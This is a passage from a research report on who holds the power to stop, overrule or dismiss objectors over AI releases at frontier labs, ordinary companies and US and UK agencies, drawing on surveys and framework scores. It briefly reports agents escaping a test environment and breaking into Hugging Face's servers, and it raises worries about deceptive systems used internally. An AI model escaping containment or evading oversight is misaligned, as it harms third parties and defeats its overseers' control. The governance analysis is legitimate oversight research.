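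The events that brought change also differ. Within a month of the oil spill, the interior secretary ordered the drilling agency to be split up, although the split wasn't complete until October 2011. An energy crisis and an expiring law helped reformers in the other two cases. Someone who wants to move safety authority might therefore benefit from having a detailed proposal ready for the next reorganization or renewal of a law, even one unrelated to safety.

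Three well-known reforms cannot show how often governments reallocate authority, because they leave out both the conflicts that officials resolved quietly in the first year and the Energy Department's continuing oversight of its own weapons plants.

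## The record of AI laboratories so far

The oldest published rules about who may stop a dangerous AI model are just over three years old, whereas Congress took seventeen years to act on its own staff's doubts about the Atomic Energy Commission. Since those rules appeared, AI companies have rapidly set up, renamed and closed safety teams, but most of the executives who had the final say then still have it. OpenAI is a partial exception, because a committee of its board now has explicit power to halt releases, and two state attorneys general can require the company to honor that power.

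### OpenAI's shared veto with Microsoft

Before OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, it already shared some release decisions with Microsoft, its largest investor. In a statement for a British summit on AI safety, OpenAI (2023) described the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. The board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, but did not review decisions to train them. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model it considered.

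Microsoft shared the right to stop a release through its joint board with OpenAI, but that right was weak in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The board may have kept meeting, but OpenAI's April 2025 decision rules give it no role. Microsoft was also poorly placed to restrain OpenAI because it made money when OpenAI's models launched.

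### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, so the directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors, and no one had more formal power over the company. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned on the fifth day. Fortune (2024) reports that three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats.

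OpenAI's board used its right to dismiss the chief executive but could not keep him from returning. The episode did not directly test the right to stop a release, because no release was in dispute. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. But a director who wants to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes ultimately relies on the threat of replacing him, and that threat is less credible now that a dismissal has been reversed.

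OpenAI's directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the three who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If that is right, the directors had no chance to use their power to overrule the release.

### Research teams without a veto

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023. According to OpenAI's summit statement, the team's goal was to solve the problem of aligning superintelligent systems with human intentions within four years, and the company planned to give it 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Former staff said the team never received all the computing power it was promised. When he left, Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products"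 (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI's Superalignment team could not delay a product, so closing it did not change who had the right to stop one. But OpenAI lost a source of evidence and two senior people who might have argued for a stop.

OpenAI's preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, changed leaders often. The company moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024, and his successor stepped down in April 2025. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee as saying that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That is one person's opinion, but it suggests that some of the team's influence depended on Mądry and was lost when he moved.

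In the August 2026 dispute over whether this team still existed, OpenAI told Constantin that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. It is now clearer who is responsible for each subject, although Constantin points out that no single team has a complete view of the risks.

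### A board committee that can halt releases

Two weeks after Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee. Its members included Altman and three other directors, so the chief executive was helping to review his own decisions. The committee had 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. VentureBeat described it as an attempt to address safety concerns on OpenAI's own terms.

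In September 2024 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an independent committee of the board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, became its chair. OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until its concerns had been addressed.

The next change came from outside. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to block the plan. They had leverage because they oversee charities, and a charity controlled OpenAI. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 on several conditions:

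- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own rules would allow the model out.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, where the chair is only an observer.

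The power was not entirely new. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the board could already reverse the chief executive's decisions. But the framework is a company policy that OpenAI can amend. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision process, so the chief executive whose powers the framework limits also has the main say in rewriting it. The undertakings to the attorneys general protect the committee's power from such an amendment, much as the executive order and the law protected the director of Naval Reactors after Rickover retired.

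The committee is less independent than Naval Reactors. At first, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The same people may therefore have to halt a release as Foundation directors and then explain the lost revenue as company directors. The events of 2023 also showed that employees and investors can defeat a board that acts within its rights.

### Releases that OpenAI held back

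OpenAI has used a right to stop development or a release at least twice since then. In August 2026 it paused some internal work on Astra. The next month it decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

These decisions are some evidence that a chief executive with the final say will sometimes use it to stop something. They are weaker evidence about what happens when people disagree, because if the advisory group, the head of safety and Altman all wanted to wait, the result would have been the same whoever had the final say.

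A written rule also supported the August pause. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it was still revising it when Astra came close. The company therefore had to work out much of what counted as adequate while a valuable model was on hold.

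### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang, a program manager, had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

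OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not say what the violations were.

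The researchers gave more detail in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X:

- Korbak said the company told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that internal policies were still being written during the investigation.
- Wang said the reason given was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
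- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter describes him consulting board members and senior executives and removing sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

All three denied leaking information about Astra to a news website, which they said had harmed their own work.

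Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company that invites evaluators inside needs rules about confidential information. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, but its explanation is too vague to check. The researchers give a more specific explanation, but they are defending their reputations and concede that the rules were unsettled.

The case is clearer about who can dismiss objectors. Korbak said he learned of his dismissal at a meeting with the head of safety, so the part of the company that depends on objectors can also remove them. The letter is addressed to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, and mentions no review by any of them before the dismissals. None of the three people dismissed held a stop right. They supplied evidence, one of them to an outside body whose findings could embarrass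 the company.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR. It had not done so two months later, in November, when it announced METR as one of four outside assessors. They also feared that colleagues would stop speaking openly, which is much harder to check. In 2024, Kokotajlo had already described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AI risks.

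There had been similar disputes before. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. In an account that appears in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he says the company had given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. In early 2026, the company fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

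A company of OpenAI's size will sometimes dismiss safety staff for ordinary reasons, so these cases do not show that it punishes people who object. But employees cannot check the reasons either. If they conclude that objecting is dangerous, fewer objections will reach the people who can stop a release.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Co-founder Sam McCandlish was the first Responsible Scaling Officer, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. The officer's duties include approving decisions to train or deploy models and making sure the policy has enough resources.

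Decisions go to the chief executive and the officer, who "make the ultimate determination". If both must agree, the officer can block a decision, which no adviser at OpenAI can do, but the wording leaves unclear what happens when the two disagree. Both officers so far have been co-founders with senior research or technical jobs. Like the director of Naval Reactors, the officer is responsible for both building the technology and keeping it safe, but lacks the director's eight-year term, which is fixed by law.

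*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, because the company promises to protect them from retaliation and lets them report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. Complaints about the officer can go to the board. OpenAI scores 25% because its framework refers to a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise protection from retaliation.

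Anthropic's most unusual body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic gave the trust a special class of shares with the right to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees also receive the reports behind release decisions, and Anthropic consults them on changes to its policy. They cannot stop a release themselves, but they have influence through the directors they choose, who can replace the chief executive.

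OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is a reason to doubt how well the trust would work in a serious dispute. OpenAI's old board failed, and trustees who appoint directors are one step further from the decision than that board was. Large enough majorities of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust may still do better than OpenAI's board did, because investors and employees knew about it when they invested or joined, and it can choose directors gradually instead of confronting the chief executive over a weekend.

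All these people kept their positions through the biggest change in Anthropic's rules. Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, unlike some companies that have weakened their rules.

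This change was not a reallocation by the definition used here, because the same people decide, but it may matter more than many reallocations would. The old promise required work to stop when safeguards fell short, much as the Navy's rules restrict a submarine until someone certifies it. Now work stops only if the chief executive and the officer decide to stop it. Anthropic's reasoning could be right, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But the change still gave more discretion to the people the policy was meant to constrain.

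### Google DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. *The Economist* later reported that the agreement would have given the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. This would have been one of the earliest cases of an AI company assigning authority over safety. Google never published the board's membership, and there is no sign that the board ever stopped anything.

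The founders then spent years trying to gain more independence. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, they wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, so that a single company would not control the most powerful AI. Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. A body made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

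Parts of this history resemble lock-in, because people with a specific alternative tried for years to introduce it and failed. But the arrangement fails the first condition of the test, because Google still had its reasons for wanting control. It was paying for the research, and its interest in the results grew as AI became central to its products. The case is better evidence that an owner will rarely give up authority over an increasingly valuable asset, however respected the people asking for it are.

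In 2019, Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later after employees objected to some of the members.

Google DeepMind now relies on internal councils. Version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, named its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Legg led the AGI Safety Council. Version 3, seven months later, replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may work as before, but the framework no longer names who reviews a dangerous model, let alone who can stop it.

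The new version also allows Google DeepMind to consider how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors have already released. If a less careful competitor has already released a similarly risky model, the same councils could approve one they might have rejected under the old rules.

### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft has the most conventional arrangement. Its framework delegates decisions about risk to designated senior executives and places the process under the company's normal governance, including internal audit. Microsoft also has a chief responsible AI officer, but the framework does not clearly define that officer's powers over AI models. The company laid off a separate ethics and society team in 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules.

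Meta also broke up its responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most of the staff to product work. Under its February 2025 framework, a leadership team makes the decisions, and Meta commits to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and its safeguards fail. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who overruled him.

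xAI weakened its rules within six months of drafting them. The draft of February 2025 committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards. In the August version, xAI "may" give outside testers access to some information, and many other commitments changed from "would" to "may" as well. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, merged it with the social network X in 2025 and with SpaceX in early 2026. Musk runs SpaceX too, so the merger did not change who was at the top.

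### How the published rules scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gives reasons and quotations for each score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. The table shows some of the governance scores. The review does not state every individual score, so some entries are bounds rather than exact scores.

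| Company | Named risk owners | Management risk committee | Release decisions | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 25% or less | 0% | 75% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 10% or less | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Meta | 25% or less | 25% | 75% | 0% | 10% or less | 15% |
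| Google DeepMind | 25% or less | 0% | 50% or more | 0% | 10% or less | 12% |

Most of the companies have written down how they decide whether to release a model, but have not created a standing committee of managers to weigh the risk. Only G42, a firm in the United Arab Emirates, scores high for such a committee. Its Frontier AI Governance Board includes its general counsel and its head of technology risk.

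The scores also show that the two leading laboratories have limited their chief executives in different ways. OpenAI relies on an advisory group, for which it scores 90%, and a board committee. Anthropic has an executive officer and an outside trust but scores only 10% for its advisory structure, and neither laboratory has both a strong officer and a strong committee.

A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. This gap is larger than in any other part of the review, probably because governance is easier to borrow than technical methods. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had risk committees and auditors for decades. If so, better arrangements are known, and the second condition for lock-in is met. This does not show that companies have tried to adopt these arrangements and failed.

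The reviewers graded documents, so they could have missed good practices that a company doesn't publish. Google DeepMind's low score may partly reflect its decision to stop naming its councils. Documents can also overstate a company's practices. The reviewers point out that companies with less capable models can promise more because they face less pressure to keep the promises, which may apply to G42.

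### Whether authority is fluid or fixed

The table summarizes the histories. "Overrule" here means allowing work to resume after someone has ordered a stop. Entries with an asterisk are inferred from who runs or controls the company.

| Company | First allocation | Main changes | Who can overrule a stop today | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive decides and board can reverse, December 2023 | Independent board committee, 2024; its power to halt releases confirmed in undertakings, 2025 | The board; for a halt by the committee, the Foundation's board* | Chief executive's role, 3 years; undertakings, 13 months |
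| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under a policy dating from September 2023 | New officer, 2024; promise to pause dropped, 2026 | Chief executive and officer; the board by replacing them* | About 3 years |
| Google DeepMind | Ethics board promised in 2014, with Google as owner | Independence talks failed, 2021; merger with Google Brain, 2023; councils no longer named, 2025 | Google's top management* | Google's control, nearly 13 years |
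| Microsoft | Designated senior executives, 2025 framework | Ethics team closed, 2023, before the framework | More senior executives* | Under 2 years |
| Meta | A leadership team, 2025 framework | Responsible AI team broken up, 2023, before the framework | Zuckerberg* | Under 2 years |
| xAI | Loosely defined, 2025 framework | Weaker wording, 2025; merger with SpaceX, 2026 | Musk* | Under 2 years |

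Several safety teams and committees at AI companies have been short-lived. Superalignment lasted ten months, Google's external council about a week, and the councils named in Google DeepMind's framework seven months. If these were the only evidence, safety authority would seem fluid, and a poor first allocation would be little cause for worry because another reorganization would soon follow.

But most of the short-lived bodies researched, tested and advised, and had no power to order a stop, overrule one or dismiss an objector. The people who hold those three powers have changed much less. Altman, Dario Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all led their organizations when the current rules first appeared, and all still do. This fits Hannan and Freeman's theory of structural inertia, and it resembles the case of the European start-up whose founders kept changing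 how they settled disputes but never gave up the final decision.

The second reading fits the evidence better, but OpenAI's board committee is an important exception. The committee, which excludes chief executive Sam Altman, can now halt a release, and the company has promised two states that it will keep this arrangement. If the committee ever halts a model that Altman wants to launch and is not overruled, it will be much harder to argue that the final decision has stayed with the same person.

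The six unchanged chief executives are also weak evidence for a fixed allocation, because the six companies together have had published rules for only about fourteen company-years. If the final decision had a 3.4% chance of moving each year at each company, the two-decade threshold, there would be a 62% chance of seeing no moves in that time. At 10% a year, the chance would still be 23%. Seeing no moves would therefore favor the slower rate by less than three to one, even if the companies were independent, which they are not.

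Each chief executive is also still in office and able to defend the arrangement. The only interruption was at OpenAI, which had two interim chief executives in five days, and neither served long enough to change anything.

### Listings and mergers as sensitive periods

If mergers, restructurings and stock market listings are sensitive periods for laboratories, changes in safety authority should cluster around them. Two of the most ambitious changes fit this pattern. Google promised an ethics board as part of its purchase of DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI made its safety commitments as part of its restructuring in 2025. OpenAI's safety committee became independent in 2024 without any such event, although staff departures and public criticism came shortly before the change.

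A simpler explanation than a sensitive period, however, is that anyone whose consent a transaction needs can ask for something in return. DeepMind's founders could refuse to sell, and the attorneys general could oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of xAI's mergers, so nobody with a different view of safety had to agree.

The two bargains have turned out differently so far. DeepMind's founders lost most of their leverage once they sold the company, and the board they negotiated had little effect. The attorneys general still have authority over OpenAI's nonprofit and can go to court if the company breaks its commitments. Two cases prove little, particularly when the successful one is thirteen months old, but they are consistent with the histories of the Navy, NASA and Boeing, where the reforms that lasted had an enforcer outside the organization.

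Anthropic's planned listing will test its founding arrangement in a different way. Securities regulators check whether a company has described its risks and governance accurately, and they have no reason to demand a stronger stop right. The listing will also bring in new stockholders, and large majorities of stockholders can alter the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The outcome will depend heavily on how votes are divided among the public, the founders and early investors. If the trust keeps its powers through the listing and the first bad year for the share price, that would be evidence that a founding arrangement can last after its surroundings change.

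OpenAI may also list its shares. The company denies disbanding its preparedness team. According to Constantin, it called the changes to the team streamlining before a listing. Companies preparing for investors may therefore simplify their safety organization as well as strengthen it.

### Powers that outsiders cannot see

Published rules and news reports show which bodies a company has and who belongs to them, but much less about how people use the five powers.

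| Power | What is public | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the evidence | Some test results, usually at release | Which results reached the board, and when |
| Recommending a stop | Which groups advise | How often they advised delay, and how often executives refused |
| Ordering a stop | Some pauses that companies announced | Who gave the order, and stops that nobody announced |
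| Overruling a stop | Who may do so under some companies' rules | Whether anyone has, and under what pressure |
| Appointing or dismissing the objector | Some departures and disputed dismissals | The real reasons, and objections that people kept to themselves |

It would be most useful to know how often Altman has refused the recommendations of OpenAI's advisory group. If the group has recommended a delay ten times and he agreed every time, it has a good deal of authority in practice, but much less if he refused five times. OpenAI's 2025 framework commits the company to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for summaries, so a record of refusals probably exists. OpenAI could publish a yearly count without revealing technical secrets.

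The largest gap in governance is internal use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that the most capable systems would first run inside the companies that built them, might never be used anywhere else, and appeared to be ungoverned while used internally. They proposed that each company set up a board to approve internal use and a team to monitor it. One of their main worries was that a company might unknowingly use a deceptive system to automate its own AI research.

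The rules have improved a little since. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework covers internal use in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight, and the company restricted internal work on Astra. But the safety committee's undertaking to the attorneys general refers to halting releases. If OpenAI kept its most dangerous model for its own researchers, the committee's strongest power might not apply, and there would be no launch date from which the public could tell that someone had made a decision.

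## Who was given AI risk in ordinary companies and government offices

Six AI companies are too small a sample for a reliable estimate of how often responsibility for AI risk is reassigned. Thousands of banks, hospitals, retailers and government departments have also had to decide who is responsible for the risks of the AI they use, and data from them could eventually give a much better estimate. So far, most surveys record who is responsible at one moment, and few cover whether that person or group can stop anything.

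### Privacy lawyers, technology chiefs and boards

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) runs one of the most detailed surveys. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) uses answers from more than 670 people in 45 countries, collected in the spring of 2024. IAPP asked them which function had primary responsibility for AI governance, meaning the rules and checks that an organization applies to its AI. The table gives the six most common answers and, for each, the executive to whom the most senior AI governance employee usually reported.

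| Function with primary responsibility | Share of organizations | Most common superior |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | General counsel (34%) |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | General counsel (56%) |
| Information technology | 17% | Chief information officer (43%) |
| Data governance | 10% | Chief executive (24%) |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | General counsel or chief compliance officer (26% each) |
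| Security | 5% | Chief information security officer (29%) |

Very few organizations had a separate department for AI, though 39% had a committee that discussed it.

The share for privacy is probably too high, because people who answer a privacy association's survey are more likely than others to work where the privacy office is strong, and they may overstate their own department's role. ISACA (2026), an association for information security and audit professionals, surveyed more than 3,400 people on who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology, and 13% the head of security, while 20% did not know. The surveys differ in their questions as well as their samples, and the answers to those questions could differ within one organization because a general counsel might write the rules for a system while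 the technology chief takes the blame when it fails.

Company filings, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), the accounting firm EY's annual review of filings by the largest US companies, covers 80 of the Fortune 100. It found that the share that had assigned AI to a board committee rose from 11% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. Smaller companies disclose much less. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that only 245 of 3,048 US companies (8%) disclosed any board oversight of AI. A company can have oversight without disclosing it, so part of the increase at the largest companies may come from more disclosure rather than more oversight.

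### Inheritance or a considered choice

Many organizations gave responsibility for AI risk to people who already handled something similar. IAPP's case studies describe privacy and legal departments that created their organizations' first AI rules and "ended up inheriting the responsibility". At IBM, the Chief Privacy Office took on AI and eventually became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Mastercard's program grew out of its privacy and data strategy teams. According to Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026), most S&P 500 boards have also widened the duties of an existing committee, usually the audit committee.

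Existing power seems to matter as well as existing expertise. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, observes that AI tends to stay with a chief information officer or data team that is already influential. IAPP suspects that some executives put AI governance in whichever department they control.

A company that compared every option carefully might still have picked its privacy staff, because they know how to assess a new system before launch and how to deal with regulators. Reusing a procedure that works is also often sensible. LaLonde and Kanthasamy's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites an earlier survey in which more than 40% of respondents who were designing AI governance used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

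The published figures allow two rough tests, with opposite results. If companies matched the department to the danger, privacy offices should lead on AI risk more often where AI handles a lot of personal information. In IAPP's data, they led at 24% of organizations that used AI to personalize customers' experiences and 23% of those that used it to automate processes. This small difference looks more like inheritance than matching. But many organizations use AI for both purposes and count in both groups, which would hide a real difference.

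The other test compares AI with cybersecurity on the boards that EY studied. Of the companies that had assigned cybersecurity to a committee, about 81% used the audit committee. If boards had given AI to the same committee as cybersecurity, the proportion for AI should be similar, but it was only about 52%. Some boards therefore seem to have made a new decision about AI, or at least to have followed an earlier assignment other than cybersecurity. Only about 32 companies had assigned AI to a committee, so this is suggestive at best. Comparing the two assignments within each company would be a better test, and the filings are public.

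IAPP thinks privacy and ethics departments are better choices than information technology. Its main evidence is that 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the European Union's AI Act where privacy led, and 74% where ethics and compliance led, compared with 36% where information technology led. This evidence is weak because respondents reported their confidence rather than their actual compliance, and because organizations where information technology led were also less likely to use AI. BSI found little evidence that any arrangement consistently outperforms the others. Even a purely inherited arrangement would not meet the test for lock-in unless people knew of a better alternative.

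### What repeated surveys can and cannot show

An earlier round of the IAPP survey, in 2023, had more than 500 respondents. IAPP (2024) reported that privacy was the lead function for AI governance in 16% of organizations. A year later the share was 22%, a larger increase than chance would usually produce in samples of this size.

The survey doesn't show how often organizations reassigned responsibility for AI, because it did not follow the same organizations over time. If both samples represent one unchanging population, the increase from 16% to 22% could mean that 6% of organizations gave this responsibility to their privacy office and none took it away. It could also mean that all of the original 16% moved it elsewhere while a different 22% gave it to their privacy office, so that 38% changed within a year. Many organizations had not assigned AI to anyone in 2023, so some of the change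 must also come from organizations assigning it for the first time.

EY's longer record on cybersecurity offers a hint of how AI oversight may change. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of companies whose audit committee oversaw cybersecurity rose from 62% to 78%, while the share using another committee rose from 24% to 35%. Some companies used both. This pattern suggests layering, in which boards add new overseers more often than they remove old ones. However, opposite moves by individual companies could cancel out in these totals.

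The best example of responsibility for AI moving between departments comes from one company, Randstad, which recruits staff for other businesses. Much of its AI program was based in the information technology department, but after the chief technology officer left, the program slowly moved to privacy and compliance. No accident or law seems to have prompted the move. This suggests that responsibility for AI can depend on one executive's interest in it, though IAPP does not report whether the power to stop a system moved too.

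### Surveys that ask who can stop a project

Two surveys from early 2026 covered something close to a right to stop projects, and their results differ widely. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 business leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Half said their AI governance or ethics leaders had full independent authority to halt important projects that failed the company's safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said a halt needed the intervention or approval of the board or chief executive.

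*Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (Frimpong and Botchey, 2026) surveyed 351 organizations around the world and asked how much authority their highest AI governance role had. Of the 285 that answered, 20% said it could approve or veto AI systems and 40% described it as advisory but influential. Another 20% said it was limited to documentation and compliance, and 14% called it symbolic.

The size of the organizations explains some of the gap. About 45% of Frimpong and Botchey's sample had fewer than 250 employees, and small organizations may settle such questions informally. Neither sample is ideal. Frimpong and Botchey looked for organizations with visible AI activity and encouraged recipients to forward the questionnaire. They found that 11% of the top roles reported to a personnel executive, whereas IAPP found almost none, so some respondents may have misunderstood the question. EY asked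 senior managers, who may believe that a colleague is free to stop a profitable project when the colleague would not dare.

The written authority may also cover little of an organization's AI work. Executives in EY's poll said that 52% of AI projects started by individual departments were running without formal approval or oversight. A governance chief cannot stop a project that nobody has reported, and even a reported one may be hard to stop in practice, since 56% of ISACA's respondents did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident.

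### Chief AI officers in US departments

The US government has written down who is responsible for AI risk more clearly than most companies have. In December 2020, President Trump ordered federal agencies to name officials responsible for applying a set of principles on AI. In October 2023, President Biden ordered each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. In a March 2024 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, made these officers responsible for coordinating their agencies' use of AI, encouraging it, and managing its risks. Large departments also had to create an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary as chair and the chief AI officer as vice chair.

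The 2024 memorandum required agencies, from December of that year, to stop using AI that affected people's safety or rights if it lacked certain safeguards, unless they obtained an extension or the chief AI officer waived a requirement in writing.

Unlike the Navy's submarine program, this arrangement probably let some officials grant exceptions for systems their own staff had built. The memorandum let agencies give the title to someone who already had another post, and many did. Homeland Security gave it to its chief information officer, Veterans Affairs to its chief technology officer, and the State Department and NASA to their chief data officers. Holding two posts could also help, because an established technology chief has a budget and engineers, while a newcomer with neither might have to approve whatever they were shown.

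President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the post of chief AI officer remained. A memorandum in April 2025 told agencies to keep or appoint one, and it kept both the governance boards and the officers' power to grant waivers. It also gave agencies another year to put safeguards in place for what it called high-impact AI. The White House now described the officers mainly as advocates for adopting AI.

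This was closer to conversion. It was not a reallocation, because the same post kept the same formal powers. The post survived a change of party in the White House, which is when Lewis found that agencies are in most danger. But the new administration wanted departments to use more AI and had a use for officials who could promote it. An office whose only job was to block uses of AI might have fared worse.

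### Two renamed institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British one belongs to the government's technology department, and the American one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Both tested advanced models with the developers' cooperation, but neither could order a developer not to release a model.

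In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which ministers presented as a sharper focus on security. The institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and presented the change as a break with regulation. The center became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, and its duties included assessing foreign AI systems.

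Both bodies continued their technical work in 2026. The American center began work on standards for AI agents early in the year, and the British institute still had its new name in December.

Neither institute had a stop right, so renaming them did not move one, but the changes did affect what governments look for. If an institute stops studying a type of harm, officials may have no evidence of their own about it, and they will find it harder to justify using any legal powers they have. Other offices often hold those powers. In the Commerce Department, for example, a separate bureau administers export controls, so the department could restrict a model without giving the center any new authority.

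### A survey that would measure reallocation

To measure how often organizations reassign responsibility for AI risk, researchers would have to follow the same organizations for years. IAPP could start such a study fairly easily. It has surveyed privacy professionals since 2015 (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, 2025), and nearly 600 people took part in the 2026 round (IAPP, *Navigate*, 2026). But it would need a new sample from a general list of companies and public bodies, because its usual respondents skew toward people who work in privacy. It would also need to track organizations that fail or merge.

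The wording of the questions matters as much as the sample. People asked "Who is responsible for AI?" are likely to answer with a job title. It would be better to ask whose decision would stand if the manager of a particular AI system wanted to keep it running and the person responsible for its risks wanted it off. The survey should then ask when such a dispute last happened, who won, who could reverse the decision, and who appoints the person who objected. Researchers should put the same questions to the manager and the objector separately, since a disagreement between their answers would be informative.

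Mistakes in the answers could easily outnumber real changes. If authority over AI risk stayed in the same hands everywhere, but 5% of respondents each year named the wrong holder, comparing two years of answers would show a change at about 10% of organizations. That is well above the two-decade threshold of 3.4% a year. Showing respondents their earlier answers, as in the study of eight European start-ups, would reduce such mistakes.

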